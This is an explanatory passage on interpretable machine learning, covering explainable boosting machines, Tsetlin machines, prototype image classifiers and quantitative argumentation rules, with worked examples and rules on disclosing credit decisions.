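From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require more. Banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

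The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts a case about this requirement, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the assessment used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the computation is not enough.

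The European standard therefore asks for the "how" that an American notice may leave out. Neither rule requires the model itself to be transparent.

### One curve for each feature

Cards are crude at their cutoffs. On the recidivism card, a person released the day after turning 40 has odds of arrest 2.7 times lower than one released two days earlier. A generalized additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

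log-odds = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For example, f₁ might be the curve for age, and f₁(x₁) its height at this person's age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. By convention, each curve averages zero over the training data, so a positive height is a reason for the class compared with the average case, and a negative height is a reason against it.

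The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns the curves with small decision trees. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which in outline runs as follows for a model that predicts death:

1. Start with the constant and flat curves, so that every patient gets the same prediction.
2. Compute each patient's error, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted probability. With a prediction of 10%, the error is 0.9 for a patient who died and −0.1 for one who survived.
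3. Fit a small tree that predicts these errors from the first feature alone, for example by dividing the patients into a few age ranges. Multiply the tree's output by the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01, and add the result to the age curve.
4. Recompute the errors and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and continue for many rounds.
5. Look for pairs of features that help to predict the remaining errors. Keep the most useful pairs and learn a small two-way table for each.

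The EBM repeats this process on different samples of the data and averages the results. To make a prediction, it looks up one number per curve or table and adds them to the constant.

The low learning rate and the rotation affect how much credit each feature gets. If the first tree could correct as much of the error as possible, age would get the credit for everything it shares with later features, such as the number of other illnesses. With small steps and rotation, overlapping features share the credit. The pairs come last so that they account only for what the single curves could not. How to divide a pair's effect between its two features is a separate problem.

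### The pneumonia study

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

Their reason was the misleading pattern that Lipton describes, in which asthma appears to lower the risk of death. A more readable system had learned this pattern from the same kind of data, in which most patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care.

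The researchers could have corrected a neural network for asthma, for example by removing the feature or retraining without those patients, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk but let them change the weight by hand.

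Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an EBM-type additive model to one of the data sets. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died, and described each with 46 features. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. The model included ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features as well as the 46 single features, for a total of 56 terms.

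To read one patient's chart, a doctor finds the patient's value on each curve and notes the height. The entries below describe a hypothetical patient whose other terms cancel out, using heights that Caruana and colleagues report.

| Entry | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.10 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Total | −0.75 |

The total corresponds to a risk of 32%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the entry for age would be −0.27 and the risk would be 20%.

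In the new model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time the error was easy to fix. An expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. Each curve averages zero, so deleting one does not shift the model's overall level of risk.

The curves also revealed problems nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patients had values in that range. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because it was normal or nobody had measured it.

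The reliability of an edited term depends on the knowledge used to edit it. The data could not show how patients with asthma would have fared at home, because few had been treated there. Setting the asthma term to zero treats these patients as average, and any positive value has to come from medical judgment. Related terms may also need editing. If a patient has both asthma and chronic lung disease, deleting the asthma term leaves the chronic lung disease term, which also misleadingly lowers the predicted risk.

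### Sampling error in the curves

A curve may look precise even where few cases support it. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then appears to fall after 100. Caruana and colleagues retrained the model on 100 random resamples of the data and used the variation to draw error bars. The bars are narrow around 67, so that jump may be real, and the researchers suggest that retirement could have changed people's health insurance or activity. Very few patients are over 95, so the fall after 100 is probably an accident of the sample. A 101-year-old's chart would still show age as a smaller reason for high risk than a slightly younger patient's chart would.

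Error bars of this kind can be much too narrow. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested them on simulated data, for which they knew the true answer. With 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 features, the 95% intervals from resampling an EBM contained the true value of the whole model's output only 29% to 51% of the time.

An ordinary EBM keeps adding trees, whereas their alternative keeps a running average of them during training, so each new tree has less influence than the last. The curves converge to the solution of a known statistical method, whose theory provides error bands without retraining. In the same simulations, these bands contained the true value about 95% of the time.

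The better intervals were five to seven times as wide, and the new model's predictions were less accurate. With 20 features, its typical error was 1.00, compared with 0.58 for the EBM. The theory so far covers only numerical outcomes, such as a person's weight, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes to later work. Their result is a reason to distrust narrow bands in classifiers, but it does not yet provide a way to replace them.

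The uncertainty matters most for small entries. If a patient's entry is +0.10 and its interval runs from −0.15 to +0.35, the data do not show whether the entry is a reason for or against the prediction.

### Overlapping features

Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93% probability of readmission. The four largest terms in that prediction were all based on counts of hospital stays.

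| Feature | Patient's value | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays ever | 40 | +0.31 |
| Stays in the last 12 months | 19 | +0.30 |
| Stays in the last 6 months | 10 | +0.28 |
| Stays in the last 3 months | 4 | +0.21 |

A stay last month appears in all four rows, so naive Bayes would count it four times. The additive model learned the four curves together, so their total of 1.11 accounts for the overlap, but the way that total is divided among the rows is partly arbitrary. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of related features.

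The sensible reading is to add such rows together and report 1.11 for frequent hospital stays. Someone must first recognize that the features belong together, which is easy here but harder with laboratory tests that rise and fall for the same reason. Better error bands do not remove the problem, because the simplest version of the method by Fang and colleagues assumes that features share almost no information, and even their more tolerant version excludes near-duplicates.

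### Thousands of terms

The readmission model has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues show only the six that raise each patient's risk the most. For the patient above, those six add up to 1.49 in log-odds, less than a third of the 4.95 needed to go from the average patient's readmission risk of 8.9% to 93%. The display includes none of the reasons against readmission.

Caruana and colleagues reply that the terms can be sorted for each patient, and that often fewer than 100 are relevant. That is still a long list for a busy doctor. A six-line extract from a transparent model is incomplete, like a summary of a black box, but the hospital can print the remaining lines and check that the full list adds up to the prediction.

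Another response is to simplify the terms. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces each numerical feature's curve with at most two yes-or-no flags, one for unusually low values and one for unusually high ones. The program tries cutoffs from the training data and keeps those beyond which the outcome is significantly more or less common than in a baseline range. It then learns a weight for each flag and adds up the weights of the flags that apply.

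In data on patients with a liver disease, 35% had reached the most advanced stage. Among the 41 patients with a platelet count of 137 or lower, 68% had. A count this low multiplies the odds of being at that stage by four, so on its own it has a weight of evidence of about 1.39, the natural log of four. "Platelets are low" is easier to explain to a patient than a position on a curve.

The simplification reduces accuracy somewhat. Zhao and Welsch compared the flags with an EBM without pairs on six data sets, using AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The EBM's AUC was higher on all six, by 0.003 to 0.017. When Zhao and Welsch removed values or added noise in three of the data sets, the flags were the most robust.

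Flags also bring back the abrupt cutoffs of point scores. In the liver data, the flag for high bilirubin begins at 5.94, although normal values end at 1.2. A patient with a value of 5, more than four times the normal limit, gets no reason for advanced disease from this test. A missing value triggers no flag either, so by default the model treats a patient whose bilirubin was not measured like one whose bilirubin was normal. If a missing test is informative, as it seemed to be for one blood test in the pneumonia data, the model needs a separate flag for it.

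## Rules and prototypes that vote for or against a class

An additive score usually gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are, which is why naive Bayes overestimated how much being female helped third-class passengers on the *Titanic*. The rule "female and not in third class" captures the combination directly. People also tend to justify a classification by pointing to patterns. A birdwatcher recognises a woodpecker by its head, not by the colour of a single pixel in a photograph. Some classifiers therefore use patterns as reasons, either logical rules or typical parts of an image.

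### The Tsetlin machine

The Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, classifies inputs by letting simple rules vote. It needs yes-or-no features, so numbers have to be converted first. In *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, Blakely and Granmo (2020) convert a value between 0 and 10 into ten features by asking whether it is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. For 5.5, the first five answers are yes and the rest are no.

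The machine also uses the negation of every feature, such as "does not contain the word *prize*". A feature or a negated feature is a literal. A clause is a rule that joins several literals with AND, so it matches an input only if all of them are true. Half of the clauses vote for a class and the other half vote against it. In the version by Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2020), in *Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, each clause also has a whole-number weight. The result is the class sum:

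class sum = total weight of matching clauses for the class − total weight of matching clauses against it

If the class sum is zero or more, the machine predicts the class.

For example, a staircase light with two switches is on when exactly one switch is up. The clauses "switch 1 up AND switch 2 not up" and "switch 1 not up AND switch 2 up" vote for "on", while "both up" and "neither up" vote against it. Exactly one clause matches in each situation, and its vote is correct. A score that adds one number for each switch can't get all four situations right, because the effect of each switch depends on the other.

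### How the clauses learn

For every clause and every literal, a small automaton determines whether the clause includes that literal. The automaton is a counter that runs from 1 to an even number such as 200. It excludes the literal when the count is in the lower half of the range and includes it when the count is in the upper half. A reward moves the count further from the middle, which makes the current decision firmer. A penalty moves the count towards the middle, and enough penalties move it across, which reverses the decision.

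Training goes through the examples one at a time. For a clause that votes for "spam", the feedback depends on the email:

- If the email is spam and the clause matches, the feedback strengthens the literals that are true of the email. The clause becomes a more detailed description of that kind of spam.
- If the email is spam and the clause does not match, the feedback weakly favours dropping literals, so the clause becomes more general.
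- If the email is legitimate and the clause matches, the feedback favours adding literals that are false for this email. Once the clause includes one of them, it no longer matches.

For a clause that votes against "spam", spam and legitimate emails swap roles. A clause's weight rises when the clause matches correctly and falls when it matches wrongly.

Much of this feedback is random. For a spam email with class sum v, each clause that votes for spam receives feedback with probability (T − v) / 2T, where T is a target that the user sets. The probability drops to zero when the class sum reaches the target. Once enough clauses match one kind of spam, emails of that kind stop changing the clauses, and other emails can change the remaining ones.

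### A close vote on an email

Suppose a trained machine receives an email about a school raffle, and three clauses match. The clauses and weights are invented.

| Matching clause | Effect on the class sum for "spam" |
|---|---|
| contains "free" AND contains "prize" AND does not contain "agenda" | +3 |
| contains "click" AND does not contain "attached" | +2 |
| contains "school" AND sender is in the address book | −4 |
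| Class sum | +1 |

The machine labels the email as spam by a narrow margin, with support of 5 and opposition of 4. This gives a conflict of 0.89 on Opoku and Banahene's scale, almost as high as in the sausage review.

A clause counts only if its whole pattern matches. Without the word "prize", the first clause would no longer match, the sum would fall to −2, and the email would be classified as legitimate. Adding the word "agenda" anywhere in the email would have the same effect. The machine assigns the 3 points to the whole pattern and has no separate scores for "free" and "prize".

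An email that matches no clause has a class sum of zero. The machine breaks this tie by labeling the email spam, so the prediction has no reasons for or against it.

### From matching clauses to a local explanation

With only three matching clauses, the table is the explanation. Blakely and Granmo wanted a summary for machines with thousands of clauses, so they count how often each feature appears in the clauses that match the input. In outline:

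strength of a feature = number of matching clauses for the predicted class that include it

Negated features have a separate count. For the raffle email, "free", "prize" and "click" each have a strength of 1, and so do the absences of "agenda" and "attached". The strengths take little enough computation to calculate while the machine is still learning, and they require no second model.

However, the formula counts only the clauses that vote for the predicted class. For the raffle email, its list would omit the school and the address book, which together form the reason with the largest weight in the table. Applying the same count to the clauses that vote against the class would include them, and multiplying by the weights would show how much they matter.

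In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) draw the explanation for an image's classification as a picture. Each clause in their machine describes a small square of pixels, and the machine checks it against every position in the image. When a clause that votes for the class matches somewhere, the program copies the clause's pixels to that position, multiplied by the clause's weight. Pixels that the clause requires to be on go into a positive map, and those it requires to be off go into a negative map. The final picture is the positive map minus the negative map.

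The minus sign is easy to misread, because both maps come from clauses that vote *for* the class. In a picture of a handwritten 0, a strongly negative area in the middle could mean that the clauses require the middle to be empty, which is a reason for 0. Clauses that vote against 0 do not appear in the picture.

### The class sum as a measure of uncertainty

A class sum of +1 is a narrow win if the target is 10, but it is harder to say how likely the prediction is to be right. Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, derive an answer from the training procedure. For a given kind of input, examples that belong to the class tend to push the class sum up, with a probability proportional to 1 − v/T. Examples that do not belong push it down, with a probability proportional to 1 + v/T. If p is the true probability of the class for such inputs, the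 two pressures balance when

p × (1 − v/T) = (1 − p) × (1 + v/T)

Solving for p gives

p = ½ × (1 + v/T)

With a target of 10, the raffle email has a 55% probability of being spam. Helin and colleagues tested the formula by training a machine on 100 copies of one input and varying the share of copies that belonged to the class. The class sum settled at a level that gave approximately the right probability. In a second simulation with two overlapping groups of points, the score was close to 50% both where the groups met and far from all the training data. A small neural network trained on the same points gave confident predictions in regions with no training data.

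The score far from the data depended on a setting that controls clause length, and it tended to rise with longer clauses. A score of 50% is also ambiguous, because it can mean strong votes on both sides or no votes at all.

The formula needed a correction for more than two classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a machine with 2,000 clauses per class was right 65% of the time, but its winning scores implied much greater certainty. Each score was calculated by comparing one class with everything else, without taking the other classes' scores into account. Dividing the winning score by the sum of all ten scores gave a more realistic estimate of certainty.

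### Reasons borrowed from a language model

Tsetlin machines that classify text usually take as input only which words occur. A machine that has learned that "plot" and "twist" suggest a good review cannot use the word "storyline" until that word has appeared in enough training examples. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, used the language model GPT-4o to supply some knowledge of word meanings before training.

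GPT-4o divides each class into more specific reasons, such as "positive due to plot", and writes 200 short texts for each. A Tsetlin machine without negated words learns 150 clauses per reason from these texts. When this machine detects a reason in a real text, the program adds the reason's most typical words to the text's features. A standard Tsetlin machine then learns from the texts with these added features. The method does not use GPT-4o after training.

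Gao and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary Tsetlin machine and with BERT, an older neural language model. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for the cancer abstracts, which are F1 scores. An F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Task | Tsetlin machine | With added words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 88.3 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
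| Reuters, 8 topics | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Reuters, 52 topics | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Short film phrases (SST-2) | 75.6 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 77.4 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

The added words helped on every task and nearly closed the gap to BERT on most of them, but a gap of almost nine points remained on short film phrases.

The explanations also changed. One review in the study reads "A crazy ride with a twisted ending." The ordinary machine discarded the rare words "crazy" and "twisted" and misclassified the review. The new one added words including "plot", "twist" and "storyline", and a clause requiring "plot", "twist" and "ending" then voted for "positive". That clause accurately describes how the final machine used its input, but two of its three words are not in the review. A full explanation would also have to include why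 the first machine added them.

Another example is the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression." The program added "immune" and "suppression", and a clause with both words then linked the text to immune evasion, the process by which cancers escape the immune system. Gao and colleagues count this as a corrected error because the prediction matches the label in the data. But nothing in the clause corresponds to "no evidence", so it would also match if the sentence reported the opposite. They acknowledge that leaving out negated words makes it harder for the first machine to capture negation.

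### Can anyone read hundreds of clauses?

The machine that Shende and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 2,500 clauses and is right 98.5% of the time. Their machine for seven attributes of celebrity portraits, such as smiling, has 25,000 clauses and reaches an F1 score of 86.6%, compared with 88.1% for ResNet50, a widely used neural network. In the CIFAR-10 machine, a single clause can contain up to 64 literals. Only some clauses match any one image, but even a few hundred are far more than a person would read, and a list of 64 pixel conditions is hard to recognise as a pattern.

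Weights make the list shorter, because one heavy clause can replace many similar ones. Across five data sets, Abeyrathna and colleagues' weighted machine needed 6.5 times fewer literals on average than an unweighted one. Readers can start with the heavy clauses, which are accurate enough to stand largely on their own. Light clauses are individually unreliable and work only as a group.

Feature counts and maps shorten the explanation by discarding the combinations of features, which are the advantage of using rules. In the staircase light example, when switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down, the feature count for light shows one clause each for "switch 1 up" and "switch 2 down". A reader could conclude that having switch 1 up generally favours light, but if switch 2 were also up, it would be a reason for darkness.

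A Tsetlin machine's reasons are therefore readable when only a handful of short clauses match, as with the raffle email. When hundreds match, an auditor can still check the arithmetic and look up any clause that seems suspicious, but this is little help to someone who wants to know why one email went to the spam folder.

### Prototypes: "this looks like that"

Rules work poorly for photographs because individual pixels mean little. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed ProtoPNet, a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are stored parts of training photographs. A reason for a classification might be that the bird's head looks like the head of a particular woodpecker. For a data set of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet begins with ten prototypes per species and classifies a new photograph in four steps.

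1. A convolutional neural network, the usual type for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch by a long list of numbers.
2. The network measures the squared distance d² between each patch and each prototype. It converts the distance into a similarity, log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ], where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
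3. For each prototype, only the most similar patch counts.
4. The score of each species is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the network converts the scores into probabilities.

One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to that species' typical head and 4.392 to its typical wing. The explanation shows the two parts of the photograph next to the two prototypes, with these numbers and their weights.

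During the first stage of training, a prototype has a weight of +1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Chen and colleagues give similarities for another photograph, of a clay-colored sparrow. With the starting weights, two of the prototypes would contribute as follows.

| Prototype | Similarity | Effect on "clay-colored sparrow" | Effect on "Brewer's sparrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
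| Head of a clay-colored sparrow | 3.95 | +3.95 | −1.98 |
| Head of a Brewer's sparrow | 1.45 | −0.72 | +1.45 |
| Total | | +3.23 | −0.53 |

After this stage, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype can be shown as a real picture. It then adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero.

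ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes, depending on the underlying network. Adding the scores of several ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, but also multiplied the number of prototypes in each explanation.

Researchers later tried to reduce the number of prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) let species share prototypes, such as the yellow feathers of two kinds of warbler. Their network, ProtoPool, needs 202 prototypes for the 200 species, and with one common base network it was slightly more accurate than a ProtoPNet with 1,655. They also changed the similarity score to the best match in the image minus the average match. A prototype of plain sky then scores low because it resembles much of a photograph,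 while a striped wing still scores high.

### Three meanings of negative reasoning

Designers of prototype networks disagree about whether explanations should include negative reasons, and the dispute is confusing because "negative reasoning" has at least three meanings.

| Meaning | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A part typical of another class is present | "The head resembles a Brewer's sparrow's, which counts against clay-colored sparrow." | ProtoPNet |
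| Parts typical of the other classes are absent | "Nothing here resembles a jay, a crow or a cardinal, so it is probably a sparrow." | NP-ProtoPNet |
| The class requires a part to be absent | "A vermilion flycatcher has no broad beak, and neither does this bird." | Classification-by-components |

Gurmail Singh and Kin Choong Yow developed NP-ProtoPNet in 2021 and applied it to chest X-rays of possible Covid-19 patients. According to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022), it keeps the weights of the last layer fixed, whereas ProtoPNet adjusts them. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, point out a drawback in how NP-ProtoPNet combines evidence. If the network has high confidence that an image does not belong to classes A, B and C but only mild confidence that it belongs to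 D, the evidence against A, B and C dominates the prediction.

Classification-by-components handles absence explicitly. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, present the current version. Its patterns, called components, do not belong to any one class. Each class has a set of weights that add up to 1, and each weight rewards either the presence or the absence of a component. Suppose the network detects a pointed beak with a probability of 0.9 and a broad beak with a probability of 0.2. With invented weights, the score for "vermilion flycatcher" could be:

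| Component | Detected | Class requires it to be | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed beak | 0.9 | present | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Broad beak | 0.2 | absent | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 0.86 |

Saralajew and colleagues show that the same score can be written with a constant and a negative weight. Here, that gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2, which is also 0.86. In the first form, the broad beak is a reason for the flycatcher, worth 0.32, because it is mostly absent. In the second, it is a small reason against, worth 0.08, because it is slightly present. As with thresholds and averages, the sign of a reason depends on the starting point. Requiring a feature to be absent can therefore be the same computation as giving its presence a negative weight.

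The Tsetlin machine uses both descriptions. In the raffle email, the presence of the pattern in the school clause counts against spam, and a spam clause requires the word *agenda* to be absent.

### The case against negative reasons, and the case for them

Chen and colleagues penalise negative weights to avoid arguments of the form "this bird belongs to one species because it does not belong to another". Rymarczyk and colleagues object that ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks for a prototype at each step, could classify a bird as a sparrow just because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which is also true of many other species. They add that ruling things out takes people longer as the number of categories grows, and makes mistakes more likely with entirely new kinds of object. ProtoPool therefore starts with a weight of zero between each class and the prototypes assigned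 only to other classes. PIPNet, another prototype network, does not allow negative weights.

This argument is strong against explanations that consist only of absences, but weaker when an absence separates two candidates that look alike. The vermilion flycatcher and the cardinal are both red, so a birdwatcher identifying the flycatcher would mention that it lacks the cardinal's broad beak. Networks also seem to learn negative evidence mainly about similar classes. *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025) reports that the negative prototypes of a simple one-layer network resembled the positive prototypes of nearby classes.

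Saralajew and colleagues defend negative reasoning mainly on grounds of accuracy. They replaced the last layer of PIPNet with classification-by-components and trained the resulting model with and without required absences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Data set | PIPNet | Components, with absences | Components, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 84.3 | 87.8 | 28.6 |
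| Car models | 88.2 | 93.0 | 25.3 |
| Pet breeds | 92.0 | 93.9 | 69.5 |

PIPNet does well without negative reasons, so the collapse in the last column does not show that image classifiers need them. PIPNet's weights can grow without limit, but the weights in classification-by-components must add up to 1, and under that restriction absences make a very large difference. The gain over PIPNet is two to five percentage points.

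The restriction exists because unlimited weights make similarities hard to interpret. PIPNet's average weight is 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so the same degree of resemblance typically adds much more to the blue jay's score. In one case, PIPNet misclassified a fish crow as a common raven. The closest match in the photograph was a patch of feathers correctly associated with a crow, but a weaker match with a raven's hooked beak had a larger weight and determined the prediction. A viewer who assumed that the closest match had determined the prediction would have misread the explanation.

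The original 2019 version of classification-by-components had a similar flaw. It divided a class's evidence by the total importance of its components. If one component had an importance of 0.001 for a class and all the others had an importance of 0, detecting that component would produce a probability of 100%. Making the weights add up to 1 removed this problem.

### The opaque step before the vote

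The main objection to prototype networks is that their explanations show that the network treated two image patches as alike, but not why. A deep neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the similarity scores measure distances between these lists. Narayanan and Bergen describe experiments from 2021 in which Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues altered images in ways people could not see, and the explanations changed drastically. The resemblance people saw between patches was therefore not always the one the network had measured.

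Chen and colleagues stress that the comparisons with prototypes are part of the model's computation, unlike explanations constructed afterwards. This is correct for the weighted sum, so the prototypes do contribute to the prediction. Tests of faithfulness are still needed to determine what each similarity score measures.

Saralajew and colleagues accept the objection. They say it is misleading to call deep prototype networks, including their own, interpretable, and they claim only "partial interpretability" for the final step. Anyone can check how the network combined the detected components and how much each one counted, but not how it detected them.

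They claim full interpretability only for a version without a deep network, which compares images with its components pixel by pixel. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was 87.4% with 20 components, and 95.9% when each component could vary in learned ways. It has not solved the harder problem of recognising birds in photographs.

In the final step, people have to name the components, because the network has no labels such as "hooked beak". Saralajew and colleagues look at the ten training patches that best match a component and decide what they have in common, but they warn that the viewer's expectations can shape the result. If all ten patches show a hooked beak against a pale sky, the viewer cannot tell from the patches alone whether the component responds to the beak or the sky.

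## Arguments that support and attack a claim

A classifier built on rules or prototypes adds up votes, and no vote affects how much another one counts. In an argument, people question each other's evidence and answer objections. Francesca Toni, Antonio Rago and colleagues, many of them at Imperial College London, want AI systems to treat reasons the same way, as arguments that other arguments can support or attack and that a user can dispute. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni followed this idea when they rearranged the reasons in the sausage review to show which ones weakened which others.

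The approach is also meant to make decisions contestable, meaning that people can challenge a decision and the system revises it if the challenge succeeds. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues point out in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that OECD guidelines and the GDPR call for contestability, but most AI systems neglect it.

### Debates as graphs

Computational argumentation, the field behind this work, represents a debate as a graph in which points are arguments and arrows show which arguments bear on which others. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 version, every arrow is an attack, and each argument is either accepted or rejected. One common procedure accepts all arguments that nothing attacks, rejects whatever they attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys the many later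 versions, some of which add support between arguments and degrees of strength.

Toni's group mostly uses the *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*. It consists of:

- a set of arguments, one of which is the claim to be judged
- links by which one argument supports another
- links by which one argument attacks another
- a starting strength for each argument, from 0 to 1

A rule then computes each argument's final strength from its starting strength and the final strengths of its supporters and attackers. In the simplest case, the graph is a tree with the claim at the top. The calculation starts at the bottom, with arguments that have no supporters or attackers, and works upwards.

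An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers helps the claim. In general, an argument is a reason for the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and a reason against it if the number is odd.

A graph can also contain intermediate conclusions. In a medical example from *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. Asthma is both a conclusion from the patient's cough and a reason for or against a drug. Evaluative AI is decision support that shows evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Yin and colleagues count intermediate conclusions as an advantage of such graphs over weight of evidence for this purpose.

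### The DF-QuAD rule

The most common rule in this work is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, who wanted to help people with "wicked" problems, which have no clear definition or single right answer. The rule first combines the strengths of all the supporters, and separately those of all the attackers:

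combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

With no arguments on a side, its combined strength is 0. Let b be the claim's starting strength, S the combined support and A the combined attack. If the support is greater, the claim moves towards 1:

final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A)

If the attack is greater, the claim moves towards 0:

final strength = b − b × (A − S)

If they are equal, the claim keeps its starting strength.

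*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) mentions the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. One argument for it is that milk is a traditional remedy, and one against is that no scientific studies have confirmed the benefit. The numbers and further arguments below are invented. Suppose the claim starts with a strength of 0.5, the supporting argument has a strength of 0.8 and the attacking argument 0.6. The difference between the two arguments is 0.2, so the claim's strength moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.6.

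Now suppose we add a second attacker, that milk thickens mucus, with a strength of 0.5. The combined attack rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This equals the support, so the claim's strength falls back to 0.5.

A user who disputes the argument about mucus can lower its strength or attack it with a new argument. Lowering the strength from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the combined attack 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the claim ends at 0.56. A new argument might be that milk only makes saliva feel thicker. If this rebuttal has a strength of 0.8, the mucus argument drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the claim ends at 0.58. Unlike lowering the strength, the rebuttal records why the mucus argument counts for so little.

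DF-QuAD has its own form of double counting. If the attacker with a strength of 0.6 appears twice in slightly different words, the combined attack is 0.84, although the repeat adds nothing new. This is a practical problem for *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which collects arguments from several language models. One version of the system therefore merges arguments that a separate program rates as similar in meaning.

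### Different rules, different verdicts

The choice of rule affects a claim's final strength. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that starts at a strength of 0.5 and has one attacker of 0.9 and two supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under the quadratic energy rule, and 0.41 under a third rule.

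All three results are below 0.5, but in a closer debate the rules can give different verdicts. Quadratic energy adds up the strengths on each side. If d is the difference between the two totals, the claim's strength moves d² / (1 + d²) of the way towards 1 or 0. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two supporters of 0.5 and an attacker of 0.8. DF-QuAD combines the support into 0.75, which is less than the attack, so the claim ends at 0.475. Under quadratic energy, the support adds up to 1, which is more than the attack, so the claim ends at 0.519.

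Alfano and colleagues also object to how DF-QuAD treats arguments of full strength. A single attacker of strength 1 reduces an unsupported claim to 0, whatever the claim's starting strength. But a claim with one supporter of strength 1 keeps its starting strength, even against fifty such attackers.

Weight of evidence is the only measure that meets Good's three conditions. Argumentation researchers have also published conditions for a reasonable rule for calculating final strength, but several competing rules meet most of them. Readers therefore need to know which rule produced a given final strength.

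### Letting a language model write the arguments

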